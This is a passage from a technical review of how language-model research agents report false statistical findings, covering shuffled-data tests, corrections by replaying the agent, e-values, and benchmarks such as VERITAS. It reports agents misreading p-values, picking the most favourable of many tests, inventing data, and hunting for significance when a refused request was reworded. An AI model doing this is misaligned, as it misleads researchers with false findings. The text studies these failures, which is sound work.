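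The dataset on Californian schools (caschools) is the only one to pass the Yes check and fail the Overlap check. The researchers take this pattern as a sign that a positive conclusion may not come from the data. The results suggest a milder explanation, that the agent could tell real data from noise on average but answered inconsistently on the real data. Its average answer on shuffled schools was 17.3, the second lowest of all, so it was not inclined to answer yes regardless of the data. Its answers on the real schools varied more than on any other dataset, with a standard deviation of 19.9, and the low ones overlap with the answers on shuffled data.

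The Yes check also depends on the number of runs. The mortgage question averages only 53.5 and passes because 100 runs make the average fairly precise. With 20 runs and the same average and spread, it would fail. The check therefore measures how consistently the agent leans towards yes, so a pass doesn't mean the evidence in the data is strong. Eight of the 11 datasets needed only five to ten runs for a stable classification, but the mortgage dataset needed about 100.

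### How agents find effects in noise

The researchers traced most of the yes answers on shuffled data to misread p-values and to choosing the most favourable of several results. Some misreadings were extreme. In the shuffled survey about affairs, 25.7% of people without children and 24.7% of people with children had had an affair, with a p-value of 0.78, and a regression gave a p-value of 0.87. The agent concluded that people with children had fewer affairs, and answered 80. On the shuffled data about teeth, it compared humans with three other groups of primates and got p-values of 0.08, 0.15 and 0.68. It answered 60, even though the chimpanzees in the first comparison had lost more teeth than the humans.

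With the shuffled data about children at eight sites, the agent chose the most favourable result. Its first model showed no effect of age and no difference between sites in how often children copied others. Its second model, of how often they followed the majority, gave a p-value of 0.006 for one site, the lowest of any, and the agent answered 70. The two models each included seven site comparisons. If all 14 were independent, at least one would have a p-value of 0.006 or lower about 8% of the time. With the nut-cracking data, one model showed a difference between males and females (p = 0.012) and another showed no significant effects, and the agent answered 60.

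An evaluator can detect a misreading of a p-value of 0.78 by comparing the verdict with the statistics. Stoffl and colleagues did this for all their claims by counting yes verdicts where the p-value was missing or at least 0.05. The rate was 0.4% for VERITAS with GPT-5.2 and 2.7% with the open models. It was between 8.7% and 11.7% when a single model wrote one script without seeing the output or revising the script. Letting the single model revise its work cut the rate to 1.5% or less.

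Selective reporting is harder to detect this way, because the p-value of 0.006 was real and the answer matched it. The evaluator has to know what else the agent tried, or use enough null datasets to notice that low p-values turn up too often.

Asking an agent how certain it is doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers had a second agent read each analysis and estimate how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual frequency at 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data, where a warning would be most useful.

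### What happens when an agent is asked for a finding

The shuffled-data experiment gave agents a fixed question, but Gunsilius and colleagues gave them much more freedom. They simulated 100 trials of a job-support programme, each with 2,000 people at four sites and nine outcomes measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of the outcomes, which included employment, earnings and psychological distress. They asked the agents to explore the data and report "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. The agents could choose the outcome, the time point, the group of participants and the variables to adjust for.

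| Agent | Usable reports | Reports with a significant main finding | Share of these whose opening gives no concrete reason for doubt | Share of these whose opening states that the finding fails | Median number of tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 99 | 97 | 85% | 1% | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 88 | 70% | 18% | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74 | 31% | 65% | 342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 52 | 35% | 54% | 378 |

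The four agents reported a significant main finding in 54% to 98% of cases, although every such finding was false. Significant results were easy to find, because with 18 independent outcomes at least one would be significant 60% of the time, and the agents could also search through subgroups. The agents differed mainly in how they used these results. Claude Opus 5.5 reported running the most tests but made a significant result its main finding least often.

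The range overstates how misleading the reports were, at least for the two Claude models. Many of their reports open with a warning that the finding doesn't survive a correction for the number of tests, or that it looks like chance. If we count only significant findings where the report's opening gives no concrete reason for doubt, the rates are still high, at about 83% for Luna, 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. A program that collects only the p-value would miss the warnings, since none of the agents gave a corrected p-value as its main result.

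GPT-6-Luna also reported a significant effect on 97.1% of 102 datasets that came from the three published studies but had a permuted or invented treatment, so the high rates were not due to the use of simulated data.

GPT-6-Luna resisted a different kind of pressure, which was being assigned an opinion. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which agents with opposite views on immigration analysed the same data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, 22 of 37 usable analyses found a significant effect in the direction of the agent's assigned view. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, none did. An evaluator who tested Luna only with opinionated instructions would have concluded that it was safe from bias, but a request for a compelling finding showed that it was not.

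### Replaying the agent to correct its p-value

Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a way to correct the p-value from a real analysis, where nobody knows the answer. Software agents can start again from the same point as often as you like, so the researchers measure how much the agent's choice of analysis depends on getting a good result. It works as follows:

1. Run the agent once on the full data. Save its analysis script and its p-value, u.
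2. Draw many random subsamples of the data, for example 200 of the 2,000 participants, and run the saved script on each.
3. Sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where the script gives a p-value of u or less, and an unfavourable group, where it gives a higher one.
4. Start the agent afresh on subsamples from both groups, with the original instructions. Once it has committed to an analysis, check whether it chose the same one as before.
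5. Calculate how often it did so in the favourable group (a₁) and in the unfavourable group (a₀).
6. Calculate the corrected p-value:

p_corrected = u × a₁ / (u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀)

The formula is Bayes' rule. If there is no effect, a valid p-value falls at or below u with probability u. The corrected value is the probability of a p-value that low, given that the agent chose this analysis. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, a₁ and a₀ cancel and the p-value stays the same. If it chooses the analysis only when the result looks good, the corrected p-value is 1.

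The researchers tried this on a well-known study of fast-food restaurants after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. GPT-6-Luna found that employment rose, with a p-value of 0.0252. It chose the same analysis again in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, which gives a corrected p-value of 0.043. The number of replays limits the precision of this figure, so the researchers also calculate an upper bound and call a result significant only if the bound is below 0.05. Here the bound was 0.052, so the result was not significant.

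The correction cut the share of false findings from 98.0% to 5.1% on the simulated job-support trials, and from 97.1% to 5.9% on the published studies with a permuted or invented treatment. In the simulated trials, Luna selected heavily for good results. It chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of favourable subsamples but only 0.3% of unfavourable ones.

The rate is low partly because the researchers cautiously counted a result as not significant when the agent never chose its original analysis again, which left nothing to calculate. This happened in 19 of 99 simulated trials. The method also misses some real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect in 49.5% of trials, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance.

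It also takes a lot of computation, with 640 replays for each analysis in the larger simulation. It assumes that the agent is about as selective on 200 people as on 2,000, that the agent describes its own analysis accurately, and that the script is correct, since a wrong p-value from the script will lead to a wrong corrected one.

### Limiting the search in advance

Another approach is to stop the agent from choosing an analysis after seeing its result. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with eleven language models in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*. They took real records from four sources, including Amazon products and Formula 1 drivers, and assigned an invented treatment by coin toss. The agents had to tell a product team whether the treatment had a significant effect. They could choose only how to use each unit's earlier history to make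 the estimate more precise, for example by adjusting for the number of recent reviews.

In one version, the agent had ten rounds to change its adjustment. In each round it saw the estimate and p-value on the full data, and it then chose which analysis to report. Each model went through 240 experiments, and the false-positive rates ranged from 9.6% to 12.5%.

In the other version, the researchers divided the data into ten batches. The agent had to settle its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's outcomes. It could then use those outcomes to improve its analysis of later batches, but not to redo the analysis it had already settled. The final estimate combined all ten batches. The false-positive rates ranged from 5.4% to 7.9%.

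The order of events seems to explain the difference. When He and colleagues used the full data to run every analysis the agents had proposed under the batch rule, and reported the most significant result, the rate rose again to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

Searching raised the average false-positive rate by about half, from 7.5% for the first analysis, which each model chose before seeing any results, to 11.1%. The paper describes this as a doubling, which is true relative to the expected 5%. The starting rate may be above 5% by chance. If all eleven models received the same 240 random assignments, which seems likely, a few unlucky assignments would have raised every model's rate. In a larger check with 2,000 new assignments, intervals from the batch method missed the true effect at about the expected 5% rate.

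The rates after searching are far below the 54% to 98% in the job-support trials, mostly because the agents here had less to choose from. Ten adjustments of one comparison on one outcome give similar results, so trying all ten raises the chance of a false positive only a little. Choosing among 18 outcomes and many subgroups raises it far more. The agents in the job-support trials were also asked for a finding, while the agents here only had to report whether there was one. A false-positive rate therefore depends on an agent's instructions and freedom to choose as well as on the agent itself, and an evaluator who wants to know how an agent will behave in practice should test it with the instructions and freedom it will have there.

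Some searches need to stay open-ended, because the agent decides on the next test after seeing the last result. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present a system for this called POPPER. It takes a broad claim, works out several things that should be true if the claim is, and tests them one after another. Running many tests would normally inflate the false-positive rate, so POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, a score that averages 1 or less when there is no effect. One such conversion is:

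e = 1 / (2√p)

The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the claim if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false-positive rate the user will tolerate. With α at 0.10, the product has to reach 10. Two tests with p-values of 0.01 and 0.04 give e-values of 5 and 2.5, and their product of 12.5 is enough. A p-value of 0.5 gives an e-value of about 0.7, so a failed test lowers the product, and the agent can't gain simply by running more tests. If there is no effect, the product has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10, no matter when the agent stops testing.

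This guarantee holds only if each test is valid given everything the agent has already seen and every result goes into the product. It no longer holds if the agent looks through the data first and then tests a pattern it noticed, or if its script has a bug. Such failures don't show up in the formula, so Huang and colleagues also measured the false-positive rate directly. They shuffled the data to make the claims false and counted how often POPPER still accepted them. The rate stayed close to the 10% limit.

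## Comparing error rates on null data and planted effects

An agent that accepts hypotheses more readily will detect more planted effects but also report more false positives on null datasets, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

Huang and colleagues measured both rates when they ran POPPER with five language models, all now old. In one group of claims, each claim was that a particular gene regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. Twenty of the claims were probably true, judging by a gene-editing experiment, and the researchers tested 50 more on shuffled data. With Claude Haiku 3.5, POPPER accepted 83.5% of the true claims, the highest detection rate of the five, but also 78% of the claims on shuffled data. With OpenAI's o1, it accepted 33.6% of the true claims and 3.1% of those on shuffled data. POPPER was therefore about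 11 times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one when it used o1, but barely more likely when it used Haiku.

Huang and colleagues treat a model's detection rate as invalid if its false-positive rate is too high. This policy is safe, but it doesn't show whether the model is bad at telling true claims from false ones or merely accepts claims too readily.

### Ability and readiness to say yes

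Signal-detection theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart, from criterion, the readiness to answer yes. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to language models that must decide whether a situation calls for an action. On one benchmark of software tool use, two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini, have almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64, averaged over the cases that need the tool and the cases that don't). But Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples.

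The theory describes each agent with two numbers:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the agent distinguishes real effects from noise. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the agent requires before it reports an effect, and a positive value means that it tends not to report one. On the interleukin-2 claims, d′ is about 0.2 for Haiku and 1.4 for o1, so Haiku's errors came mostly from low sensitivity.

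### Four agents and a simulated market

*Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, 2026) treats an agent as a statistical test with unknown error rates, and measures those rates. Each agent received 700 months of simulated returns on an asset and eight series that might predict them. It had to build a model that would forecast later returns better than the simplest benchmark, the average of all returns so far. It could try different models within a limit of 40 calls, and then had to give one of three answers: its model would beat the benchmark, its model would not beat it, or it had found no predictability. Only the first answer counts as a yes. The instructions allowed a negative answer and set no significance level.

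Two equations generate the data:

return next month = μ + β × predictor this month + noise

predictor next month = φ × predictor this month + noise

Liu set β so that the true predictor explained 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1% of the variation in returns. The other seven series were unrelated to returns. The parameter φ determines how slowly the predictor drifts. In half the conditions the two noise terms were correlated, which is known to bias this kind of regression. Liu generated 20 samples for each combination, plus 30 extra null samples with a very slowly drifting series that doesn't predict returns, for a total of 350 samples, of which 110 are null. Liu also rescaled the series and sometimes flipped their signs to make them harder to recognise.

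The strongest planted effect is a correlation of only 0.1. An analyst who knew which series to test would detect it in about 75% of samples, according to the power formula for correlations.

For comparison, Liu ran a conventional test on the same data, with a separate regression for each of the eight series and for the average return over the past year. Liu then applied Holm's correction for nine tests, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/9, the next below 0.05/8, and so on. The table gives the results, with d′ and c calculated from Liu's percentages.

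| Method | False-positive rate (110 null samples) | Detection rate (80 samples with the strongest effect) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Corrected regression test | 8% | 56% | 1.6 | 0.6 |

All four agents gave more false positives than the test. Terra and Sol have nearly equal d′ values and differ mostly in how readily they report an effect, so detection rates alone would make Terra seem the best method and Sol a mediocre one. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model with open weights, reported effects almost as often in null data as in data with a planted effect.

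A yes on a sample with a planted effect counts as a detection even if the agent picked the wrong series. An agent that ignored the data and said yes a third of the time would therefore have a detection rate and a false-positive rate of about 33% each, so the false-positive rate is the natural baseline for the detection rate.

The verdicts also varied between runs. Liu had each agent analyse 40 of the samples three times. Opus gave the same verdict all three times on 80% of the null samples, Sol on 85% and Terra on 70%. On the samples with a planted effect, the figures were 85%, 70% and 70%. Qwen3-32B was consistent on only three of the 20 samples with an effect (15%), which is compatible with chance, since three coin tosses all match 25% of the time.

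### Matching on the false-positive rate

To find out whether the agents were better at detecting predictors than the test, or only more permissive, Liu made the test equally permissive:

1. Take the agent's false-positive rate on the 80 null samples that have the same design as the samples with an effect. For Opus it is 36%.
2. Relax the test's significance level until the test also gives a false positive 36% of the time on data without an effect.
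3. Apply the relaxed test to data with a planted effect and compare its detection rate with the agent's.

Liu set and evaluated the relaxed level in two ways, using either thousands of newly simulated samples or the samples that the agents analysed. The table shows the agent's detection rate minus the test's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Agent | New simulations | Agents' own samples |
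|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −10 (−21 to 2) | 6 (−6 to 14) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −10 (−23 to 8) | −1 (−15 to 12) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | −3 (−13 to 7) | 11 (−2 to 24) |
| Qwen3-32B | −42 (−53 to −29) | −26 (−45 to −10) |

None of the three commercial agents has a clear advantage over the test. Terra detected 84% of the planted effects and the test detected 56%, but the test would have detected between 73% and 87% if it had raised as many false alarms as Terra. The intervals are wide enough that either the agents or the test could be considerably better, so the result does not establish that they are equally good.

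The two columns disagree because the 80 null samples were, by chance, unusually misleading. In 51% of them, at least one useless series was significant at the 5% level before correction, compared with 39% in the larger simulation. On these samples, a relaxed test needs a stricter threshold to keep its false positives down to the agent's rate, so it detects fewer planted effects. Liu reports both versions, which seems right, since the first describes typical data and the second describes the data the agents had.

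The d′ values can't replace this procedure because they assume that the evidence follows two normal curves with the same spread, which isn't true of the regression test. Its d′ is about 1.6 at its usual setting but only about 0.8 when the test is relaxed to match Opus's false-positive rate on the agents' own samples. Comparing d′ values alone would make the test look clearly better than every agent.

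The setting also favours the test, because every sample has at most one true predictor with a straight-line effect, and the test checks each series for exactly that. Agents can also combine variables or build more complex forecasts, but doing so can hardly help here and still produces false alarms. The agents might do better on data with more complicated patterns.

### One sentence about the 5% level

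The original instructions let the agents decide how much evidence was enough. In a second experiment, Liu added one sentence telling them to say yes only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". For Opus, Liu compared the results with the original runs. Liu ran Sol and Terra again without the sentence because OpenAI may change the model behind each name, so their starting rates differ slightly from those above.

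| Agent | False-positive rate without and with the rule | Detection rate without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% → 3% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% → 0% | 59% → 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% → 1% | 71% → 15% |

On the null samples, 100 verdicts changed from yes to something else and none changed the other way. Every run still returned a verdict, so the drop in yes verdicts isn't due to crashes.

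The same instruction affected the agents' ability to detect planted effects very differently. A regression test as strict as Opus was under the instruction would detect about 39% of the effects, so Opus's 45% is consistent with simply using a stricter threshold. Sol and Terra became far stricter than the instruction required. They detected 6% and 15% of the effects, while a test with a false-positive rate of only 1% would still detect about 25%. The instruction doesn't specify how to account for the search, so these agents may have corrected for every model they had tried as if the models were unrelated. Liu tested the instruction on only three agents and two signal strengths, and does not claim that it keeps the false-positive rate at 5%.

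### How much a yes is worth

Someone who receives a yes wants to know how likely it is to be right, and neither error rate gives the answer alone. It also depends on how many of the claims put to the agent are true. *Phantom Evidence* writes the relationship as odds:

odds after a yes = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

Suppose one claim in ten is true, so the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 9 before the agent tests it. A positive result multiplies those odds by the ratio of the agent's detection rate on planted effects to its false positive rate on null data. For Opus without the rule, that ratio is 74/34, or about 2.2, which raises the odds to about 1 to 4. With the rule, the ratio is 45/3, or 15, which raises the odds to 5 to 3.

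| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that get a yes | 74 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| False claims that get a yes | 306 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
| Yes verdicts that are right | about 20% | about 63% |
| Other verdicts that are right | about 96% | about 94% |

Without the rule, four out of five yes verdicts are wrong, although Opus detects most of the real effects. The rule removes 279 false findings but also loses 29 true ones. That is worthwhile for most purposes, but the balance depends on the share of claims that are true. If half were true, a yes would be right 69% of the time without the rule and 94% with it, and the rule would remove 155 false findings but lose 145 true ones. A researcher screening for ideas that are easy to follow up might then prefer not to use it.

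When the detection rate equals the false-positive rate, their ratio is 1 and a yes doesn't change the odds that a claim is true. *Phantom Evidence* uses this to restate John Ioannidis's argument that most published research findings are false. If a convincing result is as easy to produce for a false claim as for a true one, published findings are no more likely to be true than the claims researchers consider. Qwen3-32B's ratio is close to 1, so if one claim in ten is true, a yes from it is right about 12% of the time.

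The 63% is much less certain than it looks, because it depends on a small false-positive rate that Liu estimated from 110 samples. The 95% interval for Opus's 3% runs from 1% to 8%. A yes would be right 83% of the time at the lower end and 38% at the upper end. Sol gave no false positives under the rule, but its interval extends to 3%. At that rate, with a detection rate of only 6%, a yes would be right about 18% of the time, less than the 25% without the rule. An evaluator therefore needs many more null datasets to show that an agent's false-positive rate is low than to show that it is high.

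These calculations also apply only to effects as strong as the planted one, and agents detect weaker effects less often. The share of yes verdicts that were right in the experiment is not a good estimate of the share in practice, because 240 of the 350 samples contained a real predictor, probably a far higher proportion than in practice.

The agents' own probabilities added almost nothing to their yes or no answers for predicting which models would beat the benchmark. Each agent stated how likely its model was to do so over the next 360 months, and Liu then checked the results on data the agent had not seen. When the agents answered yes, the average stated probability was 59% for Opus, 69% for Sol and 66% for Terra, but their models won in 41%, 48% and 35% of cases. Some of those losses are bad luck, because a forecast based on a real but weak predictor can still lose over 360 months.

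### Taking the decision away from the agent

An evaluator can let an agent search but leave the decision to a fixed procedure, rather than asking the agent to be strict. Liu tried this by applying a standard forecast-comparison test to the 360 unseen months. The test gave at most 5% false positives, but detected only 25–28% of the strongest effects for the commercial agents. Opus detected more than this under the 5% sentence, while Sol and Terra detected less.

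Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, separate proposing from judging more thoroughly. Their agents propose investment factors, which are rules for ranking stocks by expected return. A referee that the agents cannot change judges each factor only on returns from after its submission, using the same kind of accumulating evidence score as POPPER. In a simulated market with planted effects, this referee admitted no false factors, while three laxer referees modelled on common practice admitted between 0.26 and 0.85 false factors per submission. Within that simulation, these figures did not depend on whether a language model, a simple learning algorithm or a fixed script proposed the factors. However, the strict referee took about 500 trading days to admit a true factor.

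A fixed procedure can make real effects easier to detect. The batch rule that He and colleagues tested did so by producing confidence intervals that were on average 13–17% narrower than those from a plain comparison of the two groups. The rule needs an experiment with known random assignment, so it would not help with most of the claims in the VERITAS bank.

### Leading sentences

If one sentence about significance can move an agent's threshold this far, a sentence with no statistical instruction might also move it. Liu gave the commercial agents the same 160 datasets three times: with the neutral instructions, with a sentence saying earlier research points to a real signal, and with a sentence saying forecasting is very unlikely to work.

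| Agent | Sceptical sentence | Neutral | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

These shares of yes verdicts combine null samples and samples with effects, so they are not error rates. The optimistic sentence also raised the share on the null samples, as you would expect if it lowered the threshold for a yes. The sentence was uninformative because every dataset came with both versions, so it gave no reason to ask for less evidence. An informative report that earlier studies had found something could partly justify doing so, since it would raise the odds of an effect before the analysis.

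The datasets in this experiment were flawed because Liu built them by resampling shocks from real returns, which repeated some sequences. A few of Terra's models used these repeats to forecast. Even if all of these cases are counted in the way least favourable to the conclusion, the gap between the optimistic and sceptical versions for Terra is still 42 points, down from 53.

*Represented but misread* (2026) tests the effect of such wording more directly. Language models read that either 20% or 80% of a set of texts were written by AI, then judged whether each text was. The higher figure moved the criterion by 1.19 on average, and every shift was towards answering "AI". Sensitivity changed by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. The threshold therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

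Telling agents that they hold a belief has less consistent effects than telling them a fact about earlier research. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had the coding agents Claude Code and Codex test the claim that immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs per condition. Telling the agents that they believed the claim raised the number of supportive verdicts from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, increases that could easily be chance. Miao and colleagues found a clear effect of belief on the same topic, even after they had randomly broken the link between immigration and welfare attitudes in the data. Their agents had to fit 100 statistical models over ten rounds and choose one to report, and opposing beliefs made almost no difference in the first round. The longer search and the different AI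 models may each explain part of the disagreement between the two studies.

An explicit request to select favourable results had a much larger effect on one of the agents. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore defensible approaches and pick the results closest to the hypothesis, Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from two to 18 out of 20, while Codex's rose only from three to five. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, so an evaluator who compared only the estimates would have missed the change in verdicts. It more often left out any rule for turning its many estimates into one verdict, and at least ten of the 12 runs without such a rule ended in support. Claude Code's 90% rate of support is not a false-positive rate, because these are real data with no known answer.

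Pressure to be critical can make a model wrongly question a real effect. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a language model finished statistical summaries and asked what they showed. With a neutral request, it described a clear, significant effect correctly in all 30 responses. When asked to be as critical as possible and look only for weaknesses, it cast unwarranted doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 responses. When asked to look hard for positive signs in a summary with no effect and a large enough sample, it made no false claims, although its tone changed in 27 of 30 responses. Another language model graded the responses. Each situation used one fixed summary, so the results give little indication of how often such errors would occur with other data.

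Balani and Panda also describe an experiment in which Asher and colleagues (2026) tested two coding agents on four published studies that had found little or nothing. The agents refused direct requests for significant results as misconduct, but searched for such results when the same request was worded as a way of reporting uncertainty.

Users of deployed systems make such requests on their own. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff compare versions of a product. Some users asked whether their version was significantly better in any seven-day period, and in some sessions the agent itself suggested removing unfavourable days.

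## Claims the data cannot settle: small samples and missing variables

An agent sometimes has good reason to answer neither yes nor no. One claim in the VERITAS bank (glioma_31) is that lower-grade gliomas with a 1p/19q codeletion have a smaller share of enhancing tissue than those without one, but the data include only 13 tumours with the codeletion and 86 without. Another (cardiac_32) is that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have higher blood pressure than healthy people. The data cover 30 people in each group but include no blood-pressure readings.

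More patients would eventually settle the tumour claim, but the blood pressure claim needs a measurement that heart scans don't provide. An agent that withholds an answer should therefore say why, so that the researcher knows whether to study more patients or measure something else.

A small sample still provides a little evidence. Suppose the tumours either differ by a medium amount (d = 0.5) or not at all, and the two are equally likely. A test with a power of 0.38 would give a non-significant result 62% of the time if there were a difference and 95% of the time if there were none. A non-significant result therefore lowers the probability of a difference from 50% to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.95), or 39%. With a power of 0.96, as for the claim about the number of frames in a heart scan, the probability would fall to 4%.

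### Where in the workflow each problem should surface

A missing variable should stop the run during planning, before any agent writes code. In VERITAS, the planning agents have a list of the dataset's groups, scans and patient fields. They must mark the claim as testable or untestable and name whatever is missing. A fixed program then checks the plan against the dataset's description.

The planning instructions also forbid the agents to substitute a related measurement unless the claim allows it. One untestable item (cardiac_28) shows why. The claim is that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have lower global longitudinal strain, a measure of how much the heart muscle shortens with each beat. The outlines don't provide strain, only ejection fraction, which usually falls along with it. An agent that used ejection fraction would get a tiny p-value and probably the medically correct answer,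 but it wouldn't have tested the claim.

When there are too few cases, planning can only produce a warning. In a comparison of 13 tumours with 86, an observed difference of about 0.6 standard deviations would be significant, so stopping early would discard a result that might have settled the claim. VERITAS handles this well because it continues the run even if power is low at the planning stage.

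However, the agents' instructions for calculating power seem to contain a mistake. For correlations, they specify a software function for comparing two independent groups. By default, the function assumes a second group of equal size, so for 150 hearts and a correlation of 0.3 it gives a power of 0.74 instead of 0.96. An agent that followed the instructions would treat both claims about scan settings as underpowered. The most common verdict on both was no, so the agents probably calculated power some other way or ignored the warning about low power.

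Even a dataset with plenty of cases and every variable in a causal claim may not settle the claim, because the data may be compatible with several different causal effects. *CausalDS* (2026) generates data from known causal models and scores agents partly on whether they abstain in this situation.

### How VERITAS scored

| Control | Measure | Open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underpowered (6 claims, 60 runs) | Evidence label correct | 65.0% | 81.7% |
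| | Verdict correct, among runs with a verdict | 54.0% of 50 | 98.1% of 54 |
| Untestable (5 claims, 50 runs) | Labelled "invalid" | 74.0% | 100% |
| | Verdict correct, among runs with a verdict | 50.0% of 16 | 55.6% of 9 |

The GPT-5.2 version gave only one wrong verdict in 54 on the underpowered controls. That figure includes the claim about IDH mutations and survival in grade 4 tumours, which the answer key labels "supported" and to which the agents usually answered yes. The right label is probably "underpowered", in which case the score could fall to about 80%.

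The open models often had the right statistics but drew the wrong conclusion. On the claim that weight correlates with ejection fraction among 60 people, their most common label was "underpowered", but their most common verdict was "no". The wording of the instructions may have contributed, because the rule for "no" begins with "Not statistically significant" and the exception for small samples comes later. A small model could easily apply the rule without the exception.

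The GPT-5.2 version also hedged on reversed claims, so some of its success on underpowered controls probably comes from a general tendency to answer "inconclusive".

The scores on untestable items need more caution, because the 74% and 100% include every "invalid" label, even those from crashed scripts. Stoffl and colleagues' figures for each phase allow a rough estimate of how many runs stopped for the right reason. Of the open models' 640 runs on all 64 claims, about 623 passed the planning checks, and 604 of these went on to the next phase. The agents presumably stopped the other 19 or so because they considered the claim untestable. Yet 37 runs on untestable items were labelled "invalid", so at least about half of these probably failed in some other way. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives about 40 early stops, much closer to its 50 correct labels.

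In the open models' other 13 runs on untestable items, the scripts apparently produced usable statistics about something the dataset doesn't contain, so they must have used a substitute or made up the data. Inventing data was the open models' most common failure in the statistics phase, occurring in 8.8% of the runs that reached it. For each of the three untestable heart claims, "no" was the most common verdict among the runs that gave one.

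The GPT-5.2 version had a most common verdict for only one untestable item, the claim that gliomas with an IDH mutation are more often in the frontal lobe. That verdict was inconclusive. This item is less clearly untestable than the one about blood pressure. The dataset doesn't list tumour locations, but the outlines record each tumour's position in the image, so a resourceful analyst could perhaps estimate which ones are at the front of the brain.

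Single models, including the small open model that did worse as part of a team, scored 98% or 100% on the untestable items in every arrangement that Stoffl and colleagues tried. These scores don't show that the models detected the missing data, because one arrangement involved no code and so couldn't produce the statistics needed for any label except "invalid".

### What merging the labels hides

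An evaluator could simplify the answer key by treating "underpowered" as "refuted". When Stoffl and colleagues did this, label accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points for the open models and 1.7 for GPT-5.2, or about 21 and 10 of the 590 runs on testable claims. They must have merged the labels in the runs as well as in the key, because otherwise every correct "underpowered" label would have become an error and accuracy would have fallen.

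The merged labels hide two kinds of mistake. A run might get "refuted" on an underpowered control, which the rule allows only if the script found a significant opposite effect or used more patients than it should have. Or a run might get "underpowered" on a claim that the full dataset refutes, because the script left out some patients. The open models did this on the claim that tumours with an IDH mutation have more dead tissue. The full comparison has 495 patients and a power above 0.99, so a script that got an underpowered result must have left out most of the patients or nearly all of one group.

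The GPT-5.2 version also most often chose "underpowered" for the claim that patients with more than 10 millilitres of enhancing tumour die sooner, which the key lists as refuted. The agents may have been right, because with 228 deaths the published formula gives a power of at most 0.86, and less than 0.80 if fewer than about 30% of the patients fall on one side of the cut-off.

The score is therefore higher because the grading no longer penalises these mistakes, not because the agents did better work. Stoffl and colleagues infer from the small gain that keeping the labels separate reduces accuracy only slightly. That is true of this bank, but only six of its 59 testable claims are underpowered controls, and the difference could be larger in a bank with more of them.

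### Claims paired with the wrong dataset

A year before VERITAS, a much larger benchmark, *BIODSA-1K* (Wang, Danek and Sun, 2025), let agents call a claim non-verifiable. Wang, Danek and Sun used GPT-4o to extract 1,029 claims from the abstracts of more than 300 published studies with public data, mostly on cancer. GPT-4o also wrote a counter-hypothesis for each claim by randomly changing it to make it wrong. This produces hundreds of claims meant to be false with little effort, but the procedure doesn't test them on the data, so some may be true by accident.

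The non-verifiable claims were 100 claims from other publications, paired with unrelated datasets. An agent that wrote a single script recognised 63% of them as non-verifiable with GPT-4o and 57% with o3-mini. An o3-mini agent that planned first and then ran code in several steps recognised 92%. Both models are long superseded, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The task was also fairly easy, because a claim about one study is often obviously unrelated to the data from another. The blood-pressure claim is harder to catch because its dataset contains the right patients.

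Wang and colleagues also found that when the single-script agents' code failed to run, the agents called the claim non-verifiable about 87% of the time, false about 8% and true about 5%. In about 13% of these cases, the agents judged the claim true or false without any results.

The behaviour behind the 87% is sensible, but it makes the recognition rates harder to interpret. One single-script agent wrote a plan first, and its code failed 42% of the time. If the code failed as often on the 100 non-verifiable claims, crashes alone would have given that agent a recognition rate of about 36%.

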